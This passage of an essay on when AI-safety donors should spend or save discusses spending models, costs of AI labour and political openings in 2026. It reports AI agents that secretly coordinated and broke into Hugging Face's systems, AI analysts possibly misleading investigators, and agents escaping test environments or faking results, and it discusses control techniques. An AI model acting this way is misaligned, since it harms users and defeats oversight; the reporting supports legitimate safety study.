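|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

A harder problem favors faster spending if AGI is close and slower spending if AGI is far off, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with decades to go and a hard problem starts on the flat bottom of the curve, where spending achieves little, so it does better to let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part. If the median forecast for AGI is 2030, a funder may not have time for its money to grow that much.

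The best schedule was usually 5 to 15% better than spending only the investment returns. Its gain over spending a constant 4% a year ranged from 1.6% in the hard 2050 case to 39% in the medium 2030 case. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI risk community was spending at most 3% a year and concluded that it should spend more.

Cook and Corlouer's figures can be roughly compared with the proposals in the August 2026 dispute over giving before 2030. Manifund's proposal works out at 9 to 15% of a donor's budget a year, which is inside their range, and MacAskill's at about 1.5%, which is well below it. But this is much weaker evidence against MacAskill than it looks, because the runs behind the table assume that there is no fire alarm. The funder can't spend anything extra once it knows that AGI is near, so f in the break-even condition is zero. The funder still saves in these runs, but only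 to spend in later ordinary years. The table therefore shows how fast to spend if a crunch-time reserve can't work, and the dispute is about whether it can.

The inputs are also guesses from 2022. The model has around 40 of them, and Cook wrote that he had estimated them after "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The starting sum of $4 billion was a share of the $32.3 billion he counted in the effective altruism movement. That total included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, whose fortune vanished a month after the estimate. Cook had also included this fortune when he estimated that the movement's money was growing by 21% a year. Without it, the same calculation gives 6 or 7%. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate in the model, though when Cook and Corlouer tried 5% growth, the best rate was still higher than the community's actual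 rate.

The 2030 column describes a funder whose median timeline was eight years. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development down. A donor who shares this view in December 2026 has a shorter horizon than any in the table.

Cook added a simulation in late November 2022 that drew nearly all the inputs at random. Among policies that spend the same percentage every year, 4 to 6% did best. If the rate could change once, the best policy was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He warned that he had drawn few samples. Unlike the main runs, the simulation let the funder spend some of its money after an alarm, with the same returns as earlier spending. Cook expected, as a supporter of reserves would, that this option made saving more attractive and that removing it would have raised the recommended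 rate.

### Why a fire alarm raised earlier spending

When Cook and Corlouer added an alarm to the main model, they got the opposite result, with the funder spending faster before the alarm than it would have without one. Its utility (the quantity U above) was 36% higher than with no alarm if it could spend 10% of its money over the six months before AGI, and 56% higher if it could spend 20% over a year. By comparison, starting with 50% more money raised utility by only about 22% in another set of runs.

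Part of the likely explanation, inferred from the equations, is that extra money achieves little after the alarm. Cook and Corlouer set the research exponent for that period at 0.05, so doubling the rate of research spending raises research growth by only 3.5%, compared with 23% before the alarm, where the exponent is 0.3. Spending ten times as much after the alarm would add only 12%. The funder gets most of the benefit from the first few million dollars and has almost no reason to save billions more.

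Earlier spending, however, becomes more useful. In the alarm period, doubling the research already done raises the output of new research by 23%, because researchers working then can build on it. Their work may also raise preparedness from the flat bottom of the S-curve towards its steep part, where each unit of earlier research has more effect.

Part of the 36% gain may come from a later AGI date rather than from how the money is spent. The alarm sounds six months before AGI arrives. If Cook and Corlouer used the same probabilities for the alarm's date as they had for AGI's, the funder with an alarm also got six extra months to work.

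Their exponent is low because they imagined that, in the last months, only a few highly skilled researchers, perhaps inside the leading company, would have the information and tools to do anything useful. Panic might waste effort, secrecy might shut outsiders out, and people who believed AGI was near might care less about being paid. They also listed reasons for optimism, including a clearer view of what AGI would look like and a plan refined in advance, but judged them weaker. The exponent would be much higher if AI labour were cheap and plentiful, as MacAskill envisages. They allowed for this, suggesting that anyone who expected to have highly capable AI tools during a slow takeoff should assume high returns to research in the alarm period.

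Trammell pointed out that the model also compares money before and after the alarm incorrectly. Because the exponents differ, the result depends on the unit of money, which should have no bearing on whether to save. For a funder who spends $100 million a year on research, ignoring the effect of earlier research, the calculation in millions gives 100^0.3, or about 4.0, before the alarm and 100^0.05, or about 1.3, after it, so the money achieves about a third as much after the alarm. In billions, the figures are 0.1^0.3, or about 0.50, and 0.1^0.05, or about 0.89, so the same money achieves nearly twice as much after the alarm.

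Cook accepted the criticism and later called the implementation "subtly problematic", adding that he hadn't recomputed the results. The problem affects only the runs with an alarm. He proposed using one exponent throughout and multiplying the results after the alarm by a constant, which is how m works in the two-period example above. Cook also conceded that if there will be many good chances to spend after an alarm, the runs without one probably overstate how much to spend early. The paper's percentages from the runs with an alarm are thus poor evidence for or against a reserve.

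Trammell also doubted whether treating all donors as one big funder was realistic enough. Cook thought it probably was, because people working on AI risk share the goal of avoiding catastrophe. The assumption matters a great deal for a small donor, since the model's best spending rate applies to everyone's money combined. Suppose the community should spend 12% of its money this year and is on course to spend 3%. A donor with $100,000 who agrees with the model should give all of it rather than $12,000, because every dollar moves the total closer to 12%. If the community were spending 20%, she should save all of it.

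### Building capacity before using it

Cook and Corlouer also built an alternate model in which the funder manages more than money. It has a stock of things that grow, K, made up of skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge as well as money. It can use up some of this capacity to produce direct work, C, which helps immediately but soon goes out of date. Examples are applying safety ideas to current AI systems and asking policymakers for favours. The equations are

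K′ = rK − x

C′ = x^η × c + λ_C C

where x is the rate at which the funder uses up capacity. Cook and Corlouer call this "crunching", and they call a period with a lot of it crunch time. In their usage, the phrase describes what the funder is doing, whereas Cotra uses it for a stage in the development of AI.

In the model, capacity grows by 40% a year at first, slowing to 20%. η is 0.3, and λ_C is −0.5, which means that about 61% of direct work is still useful after one year and 37% after two. Another S-shaped curve relates direct work to the chance of success. Since capacity grows and direct work decays, the funder does best to build capacity first and concentrate direct work near the time it expects AGI. If its median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, it should use no more than about 3% of its capacity a year on direct work in the early years. If the median is 2030, it should use 5 to 10%.

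In Cook and Corlouer's model, spending is surprisingly heaviest after the single most likely date for AGI. If capacity is growing by 20% a year and the discounted chance of AGI arriving in a given year is falling by only 10%, the funder still gains by waiting another year. The model's timelines also have a long tail, with more than half of the probability beyond the most likely date. But the probability curve starts at zero and stays low for the first few years, which makes early waiting look safe. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that giving some weight to AGI within a few years would raise the initial spending rate.

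This model supports building capacity for later more than saving cash. The 40% growth comes partly from people learning, gaining experience and earning trust, and someone has to pay them in the meantime. A donor who leaves $100,000 in an index fund gets only the fund's return. She would follow the model more closely by paying now to train researchers who could do the direct work later, much as Ord recommended.

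### Giving steadily towards an unknown deadline

Dickens (2026) takes a much simpler approach in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*. He asks how much of his donor-advised fund he should give away each year if his money will stop mattering after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world. Early donations can compound, for example by helping a young organisation grow, while later ones benefit from better information. He did not know which effect matters more, so he decided to spread his giving evenly over the years remaining before the singularity.

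If the donor knew that the singularity was five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year. If it were ten years away, he would give 10%. If he thinks the two dates are equally likely, he puts half the money on each plan, so he gives 15% of his starting wealth in each of the first five years. If the singularity hasn't come by then, he gives 5% a year for the next five. In general, if the singularity has probability p of arriving in t years, that possibility adds p/t of his starting wealth to each year's gift through year t.

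Uncertainty about the date makes Dickens's rule give faster at the start. When the deadline is either five or ten years away, the rule starts at 15% a year, while a donor certain of the average, seven and a half years, would give about 13%. The rate is higher because moving the deadline earlier raises yearly giving by more than moving it later by the same amount lowers it. With a median of seven years and a realistic spread of dates, the rule starts at around 20% and then tapers off. This held for both probability curves he tried, one of which gave more weight to very long timelines.

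If the singularity comes at the end of year five in Dickens's example, he will have given away 75% of the money and wasted the rest. He advises recalculating before each donation, since another year without a singularity is evidence about when it will come. In the example, this would raise the gift in year five to about 21% of his starting wealth and leave about 15% unspent at the end of that year. Donors with shorter timelines would spread their giving over fewer years. A donor who thought one year and two years equally likely would give 75% in the first year and 25% in the second.

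Dickens left out investment returns. He normally assumes 5% a year after inflation, which he thought too low to change the answer much, but returns would matter a lot to a donor who expects her money to double every year. He also didn't model the trade-off between early and late giving, so the even spread is an assumption of his model. The model doesn't include a slow takeoff either, so it has no period in which money might do unusual good before it stops mattering. A donor who believed in such a period would want to hold more back for the final year, but she would need to know which year that was.

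An older model of his gives money a use after AGI. The donor decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing how much research is enough or when AGI will come. If there has been too little research when AGI arrives, everyone dies. If there has been enough, the donor gets value equal to the logarithm of the money left. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best spending rate peaked at about 3% a year. With a median only ten years away, it was 5% a year for the first decade and 1 to 2% after that. With a median a century away, the best plan was to spend nothing for 50 years.

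These rates are far below most of Cook and Corlouer's. An important reason is that Dickens's model assigns value to money left over after AGI. When Dickens removed that value, the donor spent a much larger share each decade, and in some cases spent everything at once. So a donor's rate of spending depends heavily on whether she thinks money will matter after AGI. Cook guesses that it most likely won't and favours giving more aggressively. Dickens's model can't represent a reserve for a 12-month crunch time because it uses ten-year steps.

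### Models in which AI does the research

Two models from October 2026 do include research that changes as AI improves, though they concern AI companies, not donors. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides a company's computing power between serving customers, AI research and safety. If the company takes computing power from customers and devotes a constant share to safety, that share can be at most about 15%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. It does much better by starting with more than a third and reducing the share over time. Early on, the company has few computers and weaker models, so customers lose little when it diverts computing power to safety, and the safety work protects against almost all of the danger that follows.

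This is an argument for acting early, but it doesn't apply well to donors. A company gives up little by front-loading because it has little computing power at the start. A donor who spends a dollar early gives up whatever it would have earned by the window, so the more she expects to earn, the less she should front-load.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when a company should pause development to learn more about safety. Knowledge gained early protects more of what comes later, but it has longer to go out of date, and stronger models can make the research more productive. Learning first therefore "need not be best". A donor faces the same choice, summed up by m, but a company can move its own computers from one task to another. In one scenario, a 12-month pause that shifts research computing to safety makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual. A donor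 who wanted the same increase would have to buy the AI labour from someone willing to sell it.

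## What could money buy in AI labour, computing power and emergency research?

A safety group that wants to grow has to find, hire and train people, which can take most of a year. If AI systems can do the research, a donor can pay for access to a model and the work can start the same day. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries. Paying for AI labour instead would mean buying API credits to use a company's models, or renting graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models.

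The prospect of buying AI labour is the main reason to think that m, the value of a dollar in the window compared with a dollar today, could be well above 1. Money saved to hire researchers would face the same hiring limits in the window as it does now, which are partly why Cook and Corlouer assumed such low returns to late research. Money saved for AI labour would avoid those limits, as long as the systems are good at the work, someone will sell access, and people can tell good results from bad ones.

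### What the labour would work on

Cotra puts alignment first, because the other uses of AI labour depend on systems that are honest and do what people ask. She would also use AI to find and patch security flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers find them, and to speed up defence against engineered diseases, from detecting new pathogens to manufacturing protective equipment. More speculatively, AI might help people reason and bargain, for instance by finding policies that a divided public could accept.

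Cotra expects AI systems to do worse the further a task is from machine-learning research and software engineering, where developers can train a model on a clear signal, such as whether the code ran. For example, training a model to write plans that readers like is fairly easy, but training one to lead thousands of people and robots through a year of carrying out a plan is much harder. A lot of safety research closely resembles machine-learning research, so a reserve for technical safety work is a better bet than one for moral philosophy or policy design. Cotra suggests that during crunch time people could also direct AIs that are good at AI research to build systems with the missing skills, but that would use up some of the limited time available.

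OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they will rely increasingly on AI systems to make later systems safe. Wiblin points out in his summary of the interview that none has committed to using a particular share of its AI labour this way. Cotra thinks the most likely way for the companies' plan to fail is that they use too little of that labour for safety. Under pressure from competitors, a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might assign only 100 of them to safety. She doubts that a law could easily fix this, because regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research and check what each team was doing. If companies agreed to use half their computing power for safety, they would probably face antitrust problems.

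A donor could fill some of the gap. Buying 100 worker-equivalents of safety labour would double the total if a company assigned only 100 itself, but would add just 0.2% if it assigned 50,000. Labour bought outside the company can't fully replace labour inside it, because some alignment research requires access to a model's internal workings, and a company may refuse to give outsiders that access to its newest system at any price.

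### What $10 million would buy

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. As a rough guide, $10 million would cover about 4,170 researcher-days of AI use at that rate, or some 17 researcher-years of 250 working days each. The donor with $100,000 could pay for about 42 days.

These are days on which a human researcher uses AI, so someone still has to find and pay the 17 researchers. At this rate, a year of AI use costs $600,000 per person. If salary and overheads add $300,000 per person (an invented figure), $10 million supports about 11 researchers for a year.

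Some researchers use far more. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the top figure at $23,000 a day. At that rate, $10 million would last one person less than two years. Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about once a month. Three more doublings would take the median from $2,400 to $19,200 a day. That wouldn't make each unit of AI work more expensive, so $10 million would still buy as much as before, but it would be a much smaller amount compared with what the companies themselves were using.

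AI agents' success rates depend on the task. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. These rates don't measure safety research directly, but safety teams do plenty of similar engineering.

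The failures matter because someone has to find them. Suppose a researcher gives an agent tasks that would each take her three hours. She catches every failure, but checking each result takes her an hour, so she can check eight in an eight-hour day. If the agent succeeds 79% of the time, she ends the day with about 19 hours' worth of finished work. At 46% she has about 11 hours' worth, and at 25% only six, which is less than if she had done the tasks herself. If she could check each result in 15 minutes, even the 25% rate would give her 24 hours' worth. A donor who expects to buy a lot of AI labour later therefore has good reason to pay now for faster ways of checking it, such as automated tests.

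Somebody also has to choose the problems and supervise the work. Wiblin pointed out that if spending rose very rapidly, there would be too few people to do this, so AI systems would also have to manage projects and oversee other AI systems. Cotra worried that AI systems might become extremely good at mathematics or technical safety research but remain poor at a grantmaker's job. If that happened, donors could afford far more research than they could direct.

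Checking AI work is harder still if the AI might be working against its users. Wiblin suggested that this mattered most for alignment research, where people would be asking a system they didn't trust to help make itself trustworthy. Cotra disagreed, arguing that a misaligned AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have just as much reason to do poor work on biodefence. She was fairly optimistic that control techniques, which aim to get useful work safely from a system that may be untrustworthy, would be good enough for early systems. If they aren't, or if people have to check everything so closely that work slows to a human pace, buying more AI labour won't help much.

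### Will anyone sell the best models?

In October 2025, Cotra expected that outsiders could still buy good AI labour at the start of crunch time. The leading companies seemed to be within about a month of each other, and a company with close rivals has to sell access or lose customers and disappoint its investors. She was much less sure about later. Two companies growing at the same steady rate keep the same ratio between them, but if growth keeps speeding up, the leader reaches each faster stage first and pulls away. It could then keep its best system secret and sell one only slightly better than its competitors'.

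A donor can't count on being able to buy the strongest systems late in the critical period, even if they are on sale when it begins. She could use weaker ones, but they would need more computing power to do the same research. If every three months of progress halves the computing power needed, a model six months behind needs four times as much. Most safety work might still be feasible, but the disadvantage would be more serious for someone using a weaker model to find flaws in a much more capable one.

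A company might also sell access at a price that few donors could pay. During an intelligence explosion, it could use the same chips to develop its next model, so an outside customer would have to pay more than that use is worth to the company. Cotra suggests hedging by owning assets that gain value when computing becomes expensive, such as shares in Nvidia. If the price of AI labour triples before the window, a $10 million cash reserve would buy a third as much, while a reserve invested in shares that also triple would buy the same amount as before.

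The hedge protects the donor's buying power but doesn't increase it. In the break-even condition, G rises to 3 and the higher price divides m by 3, so the product doesn't change. A donor who hopes for tenfold returns on AI shares and also plans to buy AI labour at today's price may be overlooking that the same boom could raise that price. But MacAskill expects thinking to become very cheap, and if better software lowers the cost of AI labour faster than demand raises it, her shares could grow while prices fell.

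### Buying ahead, holding cash or arranging access

Cotra's most extreme hedge is to own chips, rent them to businesses in ordinary times and take them back for safety work in crunch time. The donor would also need a good model to run on them. Without a deal with an AI company to run its latest model, the donor would have to use open-weight models, which anyone can download. The donor would also have to run a data centre or pay someone else to do it, which makes little sense for someone with $100,000.

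A donor could reserve future computing time at today's price. Suppose a supplier accepts a $2 million deposit now for computing time in 2028 that would cost $10 million today. The donor would pay the remaining $8 million in 2028. If the market price triples by then, she saves $20 million. If it halves, she can give up the deposit and buy the same time elsewhere for $5 million, which leaves her $2 million worse off than if she had waited. If those are the only two possibilities, the contract is worthwhile when the chance of a tripling is above about 9%. This calculation assumes that the supplier will honour the contract even if the price triples, but it would be tempted to break the contract if the penalties were less than $20 million.

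In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received that share. The promise was far more specific than anything Cotra found in the companies' plans two years later, but no outside party could enforce it. A donor who reserves computing power should therefore seek a contract with penalties if the provider fails to deliver it.

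Cash is more flexible than prepaid computing time. If AI systems turn out to be poor at safety research, a donor with cash can pay people, buy protective equipment or fund a project nobody has thought of yet, while a donor who has already paid for computing time has to use it or resell it. But having cash doesn't guarantee that computing capacity will be available or that the donor will be allowed to use a particular model.

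Arranging access may need little money. AI companies give free use of their models to METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to the most advanced models in ChatGPT. Both arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill, and a company under pressure could end them when they mattered most. Still, access is the best of the three to work on first, because neither cash nor reserved chips will let a donor use a system that its owner has decided not to share. She could pay people now to negotiate terms with several companies, covering who may use an internal model, for what, how much, and under whose supervision.

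### Emergency research after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers study how the agents had behaved and why. Three people began work on OpenAI's premises that evening: Cotra, who had left grantmaking for METR; her colleague Hjalmar Wijk; and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who was working for METR on contract.

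They spent six days there over three visits. They sent OpenAI a first report on 1 August, after the first visit, and expanded it twice as they received more data. The final version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement.

The work was possible only because AI did most of the reading. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They used roughly $400,000 in API credits in six days, or about $22,000 per person per day, close to the highest figure for OpenAI's own researchers. At that rate, a team of three would use $10 million in 150 days. A funder that wanted to spend $1 billion this way in 12 months would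 need about 41 such teams working every day.

More money wouldn't have solved the problem of checking the AI analysts' work. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that the analysts had misled them, because the model they used had taken part in the attack. They thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

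Other limits depended on OpenAI. It gave the investigators free API credits and raised their limit on its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Nine of its researchers spoke with them in some depth. The records OpenAI had supplied by the second visit covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. The investigators could be confident they had seen most of it only after the company assembled a larger set. They were never able to run the internal model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

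Earlier donations made the quick start possible. METR relies mainly on donations, accepts no money from AI companies and took no payment from OpenAI for this investigation. Wijk and Cotra were already on its staff, and there was no time to apply for a grant between the agreement and the first evening's work. METR had also prepared in other ways. Earlier in the year it had worked with four companies, including OpenAI, on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside those companies. The day before the agreement, it had published a description of what an independent investigation could cover. Six of the investigators' seven questions closely matched questions in that description.

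A donor holding $10 million for such an emergency would have had very little to pay for, because the investigators already had jobs and OpenAI supplied the AI labour for free. Her money would have mattered if OpenAI had allowed the investigation but charged for its models. It could also have made the investigators less dependent on a gift from the company they were investigating. A few hundred thousand dollars would have been enough for either purpose, and METR could have acted faster with that money already in its account than if it had to ask her for it.

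The need for investigations could grow. The Decoder reported that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At $400,000 each, the AI labour for investigating all 44 would cost about $18 million. A large donor could easily afford that, but would also need enough experienced investigators and companies willing to give them access.

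### Work that has to start earlier

Some problems take time to solve however much AI labour a donor buys. Cotra's examples include making protective equipment and getting American and Chinese officials to meet, argue and ratify an agreement. Even pure theory can be slow if it has the serial depth that Ord described, because 100 AI systems working in parallel may find each insight sooner but still have to find the insights in order.

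Cotra recommends concentrating now on what AI systems will be least able to speed up later. Stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment are strong candidates. If a factory takes 18 months to build, money released at the start of a 12-month window produces nothing in time, so f is zero for that project however large the reserve is. Governments also need to start using AI early. Otherwise, in her comparison, regulators may be driving horses and buggies while the companies they oversee drive fast cars.

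Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* argues that because organisations also need time to expand, hire and plan, "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years." For that kind of spending, m is below 1. Coefficient Giving is also encouraging grantees to budget more for computing power, which gives them practice at using AI labour before they depend on it. Cotra wants funders to test repeatedly which of their grantees' work AI can do, and to keep track of how much of their giving pays for it. A donor with $100,000 could help on a small scale by paying for one safety group to run such a trial this year. She would learn how much of the work a person still had to redo, which would help her estimate m more than any general forecast would.

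Ideas also take years to spread. Cotra gives the example of a treaty under which the US and China would slow AI development and use much of their computing power to solve the problems AI creates. During crunch time, AI systems might work out the details of such a treaty within days, but politicians are unlikely to ask them to if they have never heard of the idea.

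## Would money count for more when a political opening comes?

Cotra's warning that politicians won't ask for a treaty they have never heard of fits a well-known theory of how governments change policy. The political scientist John Kingdon described three mostly independent streams of activity. In the first, events, journalists and campaigners turn a situation into a problem that people want solved. In the second, experts and officials work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants one. The third is politics, which shifts with elections, public mood and changes in who holds office. Major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and politicians willing to act come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. These windows are usually brief, because attention moves elsewhere or officials take a small step and treat the matter as settled.

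A political opening may come before crunch time, during it or not at all. How much a donor can achieve during an opening depends on what others have already prepared. She can pay for advertising, polls and plane tickets within days, but she can't quickly get a draft bill that lawyers have tested or an expert whom congressional staff have trusted for years.

Suppose that, during an opening, a well-prepared bill has a 10% chance of passing and a hastily written one has a 1% chance, and that a $5 million campaign would multiply either chance by 1.5. The campaign would add five percentage points for the prepared bill and half a point for the hasty one. These figures are invented, but if late money multiplies a bill's chance of passing, its value depends mostly on preparation that somebody has to fund beforehand.

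### The opening of autumn 2026

In the United States, attention to AI risk rose sharply two months after the Hugging Face attack. On 9 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, which grew when the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

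On 29 September, 20 days after Coxon's announcement, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

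In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger legislation, including mandatory outside testing and giving the government power to block risky training. One of Trump's advisers called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

So by late September many people recognised the problem, but the president didn't want binding rules. Donors would have had to change his mind within three weeks, and it is hard to see how extra money could have done that.

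### Who was ready, and what they spent

Some groups were already organised by the day of Coxon's announcement, when a coalition sent Trump the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). It asked him to publish the government's confidential framework for reviewing powerful AI models before their release. Semafor reported that the coalition included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity. Sending a letter costs almost nothing, but groups from the left and right need time to build the relationships that make a joint letter possible.

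Public First, a political network that wants stronger AI safeguards, already had money when attention surged eight weeks before the midterm elections. Anthropic had given the network's nonprofit arm $20 million in February and promised another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI regulation* (2026). But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the group from using its gifts on elections, so the group could spend them on lobbying or public education but not on helping candidates.

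Other money arrived after the surge, much of it through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in mid-October that Guardrails Alliance, a pro-safety super PAC, had announced $1.65 million in new donations. It had spent $1.2 million opposing candidates backed by Leading the Future, the largest network against strict regulation. Tomorrow Together, a new safety committee, announced $4 million in spending, and Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety. Donors and committees could evidently move several million dollars within about five weeks. Their disclosures don't show whether anyone had saved for such a moment, or what the spending achieved.

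Leading the Future, by contrast, had a problem that more money wouldn't have fixed. It still held more than $20 million in October, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) put its balance at just over $20 million after the election. Hashim and Irwin argue that it had committed itself to overriding state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard, a position that became untenable as voters turned towards regulation.

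### Did money or preparation limit them?

Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, describes grassroots groups as badly underfunded and says more money would be useful in "weeks, not months". Gates used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy, and the groups wrote most of their own entries, so the piece is partly an appeal for funds. But Gates also warns that turning money into results takes time. A 2025 list, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, recorded most of the groups it covered as actively looking for funding, though most nonprofits would say the same.

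Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, wants new organisations that can investigate AI incidents and verify companies' safety claims. He told 80,000 Hours that many such projects could attract substantial philanthropic funding but lacked people willing to build them. He is well placed to know what large funders would support, though they would support few of the protest and campaign groups on Gates's list.

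Tom Milton gave 80,000 Hours an example of missing preparation. His company, Amodo Design, builds tools to check how data centres use their chips. If the US and China agreed to pause the training of new models, such tools could show that a data centre was only running existing ones. Milton estimates that about 50 engineers worldwide work on this. They have to design the hardware and test its security, both governments have to try to break it, and a factory has to make it. If the two countries struck a deal next month, he says, their only option would be to shut data centres down entirely. Milton would benefit from more spending in his field, but a donor can't avoid those lead times by giving more later.

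The accord also created a sudden demand for auditors. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. A donor who released a reserve on the day the companies signed the accord would have had three months to help. An established evaluation group might have used her money to hire staff, but a new group could hardly have earned the trust of companies and officials in that time.

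None of these accounts identifies a proposal that failed that autumn because its backers ran out of money, or one that succeeded because they had money in reserve. Verification and auditing seem to be limited more by a lack of preparation than by a lack of money, though the reverse may have been true for grassroots campaigns. White House opposition was probably a bigger obstacle to binding federal rules than either.

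### The case for keeping money free

No donor could have known a year earlier that a resignation would set off the surge, or that it would come in September. A donor who had promised all her money to a three-year research programme couldn't have responded. Choosing an agenda too early is also risky. Leading the Future raised its money for a fight that changed before the election.

Another political opening may come. Democrats won big in November, but Congress needs 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto, and Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners that tough AI rules lacked that much support. He expects that slowing the race meaningfully will take another warning at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. He thinks politicians' response will depend on which ideas are already available, so people should work out the details now. One of his suggestions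 is to let companies use a model internally only if its training finished at least six months earlier. Deciding what counts as finished training could take lawyers and engineers months, and a donor could pay them to start before anyone in Congress is interested.

This supports keeping a reserve as well as preparing. As with METR's investigation, the money would probably have been most useful if a prepared group had already had it in the bank, since only 20 days separated Coxon's announcement from the accord.

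### Elections don't wait for crunch time

Advocates of early giving point out that political agendas form early. The first people to define an issue influence what everyone else asks for, and the 2026 campaigns will affect what candidates promise in 2028. These points add to Manifund's case for spending on both elections.

The electoral calendar makes this objection stronger. The Congress elected in November 2026 will sit until January 2029. If crunch time comes in 2028, those members will vote on any emergency law, and by then a reserve can affect who they are only through the occasional special election. If it comes in 2029, voters will already have chosen the president and Congress in November 2028. A donor who wants to influence that choice has to spend in 2027 and 2028, before the period she is saving for.

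A 12-month crunch time that begins at a random point in the two-year federal election cycle has a 50% chance of including a general election, but only a 25% chance of including one at least six months after it begins. Even then, the parties may already have chosen their candidates. In the break-even condition, f is therefore close to zero for much of the election spending a donor might plan. She could keep a separate election fund with a fixed spending date, but it wouldn't be a crunch-time reserve.

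Donors who wait for attention to surge can miss the primaries. In 2026, attention surged in September, but the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District was in June. The AI super PAC Public First spent about $15 million there supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and another, Leading the Future, spent more than $8.1 million against him, according to Stan. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, though Public First's spending may have encouraged other candidates to take up the issue.

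Spending later did not reliably succeed either. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won. These results make it unsafe to assume that a large sum can decide an election. They don't prove that late money has no effect, because committees often spend most where they expect a close contest, and a strong year for Democrats hurt the Republicans whom Fairshake supported.

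A very rich donor can give large sums late in a campaign. Elon Musk gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and mid-October, according to Shultz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*. Someone that rich doesn't need years to build up a reserve, but still has to wait for an election.

### What the law lets a donor do with her reserve

US law treats money differently depending on where the donor puts it. The main categories take their names from sections of the tax code.

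| Recipient | Lobbying | Election work | Limit on one person's gift | Tax deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
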